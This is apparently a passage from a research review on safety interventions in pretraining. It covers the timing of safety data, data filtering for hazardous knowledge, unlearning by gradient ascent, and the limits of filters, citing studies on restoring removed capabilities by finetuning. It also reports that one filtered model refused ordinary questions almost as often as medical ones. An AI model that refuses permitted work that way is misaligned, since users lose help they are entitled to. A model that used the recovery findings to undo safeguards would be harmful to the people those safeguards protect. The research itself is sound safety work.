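In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, examples of refusals, and a special tag that marked harmful text. The models saw only safe text until this data was added, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

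With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before further training. After finetuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. Starting immediately was best when the researchers used the tag during generation to discard continuations that seemed to lead to harmful text. Training only on safe text produced the least safe model before finetuning.

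That last result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but poorly for tendencies such as compliance with harmful requests or toxicity, which requires no special knowledge.

The timing result is confounded because models that started later also saw less safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. But an intermediate amount of safety data could be best for reasons unrelated to timing.

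Glarou and Jaggi controlled for this by keeping the number of gradient ascent steps the same. Starting at 60% of pretraining made medical knowledge 1.2 times harder to restore than starting at the beginning in the smallest model, 1.7 times harder in the next and 1.2 times harder in the one with 521 million parameters. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting at the beginning did less harm to knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model must learn to represent medicine separately before training can suppress it selectively, and that larger models reach this point sooner. They pretrained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Gradient ascent also continued until the end of pretraining in every run, so it is unclear how much of its effect would survive long ordinary training afterwards.

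### What developers do

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering of pretraining data for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the companies that mentioned such filters explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then pretrained models on what remained. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no loss on standard tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction relative to guessing, which fits a test where guessing gives 25%. Because the model trained without filtering already scored close to guessing, the experiment provides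 little evidence about how a filter would affect a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI states in the model card for gpt-oss, its downloadable models from 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially on biosecurity, reusing filters from GPT-4o. It also simulated an attacker by finetuning the larger model for biology and computer security, and concluded that the finetuned model still didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. This kind of test is more useful to a developer than a benchmark score because it measures what an attacker could achieve with the released weights. But OpenAI published no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, so the test can't show how much the filter contributed.

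Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, rely on filtering more heavily. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and ESM3-open, which was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Finetuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities its developers had meant to limit.

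### Errors, costs and late discoveries

Filters remove useful text along with dangerous text. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is a target. The resulting losses may not show up in general test scores. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, filtering out medicine barely affected performance on general text but made correct answers to biology questions less probable at every model size. That could be a serious problem for a company that sells a model to biologists. Separate modules would reduce the problem, because trusted users could keep the full model.

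A filter can also miss documents it should remove. Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their filter's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but removed more harmless text. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective with size, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A capable model might also work out missing facts from the science left in its training data, much as a model can infer an unlearned fact from related ones.

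Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to understand dangerous material in order to refuse to discuss it, as some researchers worry, by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model pretrained with medical tokens replaced refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Knowledge of medicine was evidently not necessary for refusal, but the type of filter affected how well the model learned which questions to refuse.

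The hardest objection to answer is that some hazards are recognised only after training. Filtering and separate modules both require the developer to choose the subject in advance, and correcting an omission requires another pretraining run. Distillation after unlearning can still help with hazards found later. It takes most of the compute of a new pretraining run if the developer does it only for safety, but adds much less if the developer already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one. Only the distilled model gains the protection, so the developer would have to keep the original weights private.
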